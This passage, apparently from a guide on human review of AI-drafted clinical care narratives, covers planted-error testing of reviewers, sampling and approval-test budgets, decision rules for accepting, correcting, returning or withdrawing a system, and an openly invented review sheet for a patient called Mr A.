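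The best available evidence on the assumption comes from tests of software. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed single facts from clinical notes and measured how often automatic checkers flagged the altered notes. They then ran the checkers on notes from commercial products in which a panel had confirmed real omissions. One checker flagged 24.6% of the altered notes but 51.7% of the commercial notes, and its false-alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 22.4%. Its performance on planted errors was therefore a poor predictor of its performance on real notes, and the same may be true of people.

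Different kinds of error need separate counts. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. People may not share this weakness. In an experiment cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

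Suppose the coordinator's 14 finds consisted of 11 of 12 planted misstatements and 3 of 8 planted omissions, and that 2 of the 6 real errors she found were omissions. The estimate becomes

4 ÷ (11 ÷ 12) + 2 ÷ (3 ÷ 8) ≈ 9.7.

More than half of the estimated real errors would then be omissions, and she would have missed most of those. The numbers are too small for a precise estimate, but they would strengthen the case for a fixed list of required facts.

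Good planted errors take some work to make. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a design for scientific papers that a hospital could adapt. Each paper has one clean copy, to measure false alarms, and three copies with a few errors each, graded from subtle to blatant. Omissions are the hardest to plant because clinical notes repeat facts. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. In most of the others, the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

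Planting an obvious error in a draft tests only whether anybody is reading it. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) describes an option in Axon's software that inserts silly sentences into drafts, such as one about a flying squirrel. Axon's chief executive conceded that most agencies said they wouldn't use the feature. Plausible errors should never be planted in live documents, because a missed one could harm somebody. Planting them in copies avoids this danger, but reviewers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual.

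Twenty errors are also too few to rank staff. A colleague who found 11 might be just as good as the coordinator. The results are more useful when pooled across a team and combined with how often people check. If staff check 70% of narratives properly, catch 70% of the errors in those and catch none in the rest, they catch 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all errors.

### Dividing the work

Every narrative needs its own check against the notes, because good results on a hundred other patients would not make S4 true. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, argues that statistical methods do not apply to a generated document because a judgement about one output does not carry over to another. That is right for an individual document, but an organisation deciding whether to adopt a system needs to know its error rate, because the decision covers every narrative the system will write.

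| When | Work | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Every narrative | Save the record, check the claims against the notes, and look for facts that must appear | Minutes for a short file |
| Before approving a system | Repeat requests, remove and alter notes, vary the prompt | 240 requests for a file like Mr A's, plus a shorter set on other files |
| After a change to the model, prompt or template | Run the old and new versions on the same files | 400 requests for ten files at 20 runs per version |
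| Every month | Have a second person check a random sample of signed narratives, and rerun a few test files | Perhaps 5% of narratives |
| Twice a year | Test reviewers with planted errors | At least 20 errors per team, of several kinds |

These intervals and amounts are suggestions, and a busier or riskier service would need more. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot that shows sampling is practical. Thirty-one physicians used an AI tool for 7,545 notes over two months and rated 356 of them (4.7%). They checked for content included or omitted by accident, invented content and bias, and scored the possible harm of each error from 0 to 5.

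Checking every narrative is the largest continuing demand on staff time. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking, reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, 30 narratives a week would take a little over two hours. The review also cites evidence that human checking of notes made by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Mishearings may be easier to notice than mistakes in a fluent summary, so checking AI-written narratives may not reduce errors as much.

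For Mr A, the approval tests consist of a baseline, five removals, three alterations and three prompt variants. At 20 runs each, they need

(1 + 5 + 3 + 3) × 20 = 240 requests.

Each request produces about 2,000 tokens, nearly all of them reasoning, for a total of roughly 480,000. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, this would cost $12. Reading the results takes the most effort. At two minutes per narrative, counting the claims takes eight hours.

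Running the full set on ten files would take 80 hours. A faster plan is to run the full set on one file and only the baseline and the two most revealing changes on the other nine. That would take 240 + 9 × 60 = 780 requests and 26 hours of reading. Software could count the claims, provided that someone checks a sample of its counts against a person's.

The budget is only enough to detect large effects. The coordinator has actually sent about 440 requests because she followed up several unclear results, and the comparison of Mr A with Mrs A is still unresolved.

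### Four possible decisions

Reviewers need to know in advance what action each finding leads to. Otherwise, a tired reviewer with a deadline may treat every fault as something she can fix with an edit.

| Decision | When to choose it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The notes support every claim that matters, no important fact is missing, and a person has made any recommendation | The reviewer signs that version |
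| Correct | The reviewer can fix every fault from the notes | She edits the text, and reports any fault that might recur |
| Return | The notes conflict, are out of date or lack something essential, or the record does not show what the model received | The person who requested the draft resolves the problem, and nobody uses the draft meanwhile |
| Withdraw the system | A serious error keeps recurring, a recommendation depends on something it shouldn't, or more errors get past reviewers than the organisation has agreed to tolerate | Staff write the affected documents or sections themselves |

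A reviewer can accept, correct or return a single document, but withdrawal applies to the system that wrote it. A reviewer may have to correct a narrative and also ask for the system to be withdrawn. Any reviewer should be able to stop using the system for a task immediately, but only a named manager should be able to restart it. Withdrawal can also be partial. Poursoltan and colleagues list narrower steps to take before decommissioning a system, such as refining the prompt, restricting use in high-risk settings and suspending the system temporarily.

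The organisation should decide how many faults it can tolerate before it sees any results. If drafts contain an average of two important faults and reviewers catch 70% of them, signed documents will still contain an average of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 faults, or 60 per hundred documents. That might be tolerable in internal memos but not in care decisions. Improving either the drafts or the checking would lower the figure, but improving the drafts is usually safer because it doesn't depend on reviewers' attention.

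### The review sheet for Mr A

A review sheet puts the findings and decisions on one page. It should also list what nobody tested, because a later reader may otherwise assume the signature covers everything. These entries are invented, like the rest of the case. A real sheet would give names as well as job titles.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | Mr A's care review, requested 16 March, 14:02; raw output of 53 words |
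| Checks on the text | Twelve claims compared with N1 to N5; twelve facts in the notes compared with the narrative |
| Faults in the text | S3 states the daughter's report as fact. S4 changes "declined" to "could not". The notes contain neither the dizziness claim nor the recommendation. The narrative omits Mr A's wish to go home and his daughter's worry. |
| Tests of the system | Residential care appears in 14 of 20 repeats, in 4 without the physiotherapist's note and in 1 without the instruction to recommend. The stairs error appears in all 20 repeats. Deleting the earlier falls, the model's main stated reason, made little difference. |
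| Unclear | Whether the patient's sex affects the recommendation (18 of 20 for Mrs A, 14 of 20 for Mr A) |
| Not tested | Whether the notes are true; why Mr A declined the stair test; the effect of the supplier's hidden instructions; other patients' files; the model's internals |
| Decision on the narrative | Correct. Care coordinator, 17 March |
| Decision on Mr A's care | Not made here. The care team will decide after talking to him and his daughter |
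| Decision on the system | Recommendations withdrawn. Summaries may continue, but staff enter the results of mobility tests themselves. Clinical governance lead, 30 March |
| Next review | After tests of the new prompt on ten files, or after any change to the model if that comes first |

The coordinator corrected the narrative the day after the request. She needed only the notes, so she didn't wait for the tests of the system. The signed version reads: "Mr A is 78, lives alone and fell in his kitchen on 9 March without losing consciousness. He has no fracture. His daughter reports two earlier falls this year. He walks 20 metres with a frame and declined the stair test. He takes amlodipine. He wants to go home and his daughter is worried." It contains all twelve facts from the notes and is one word longer than the draft.
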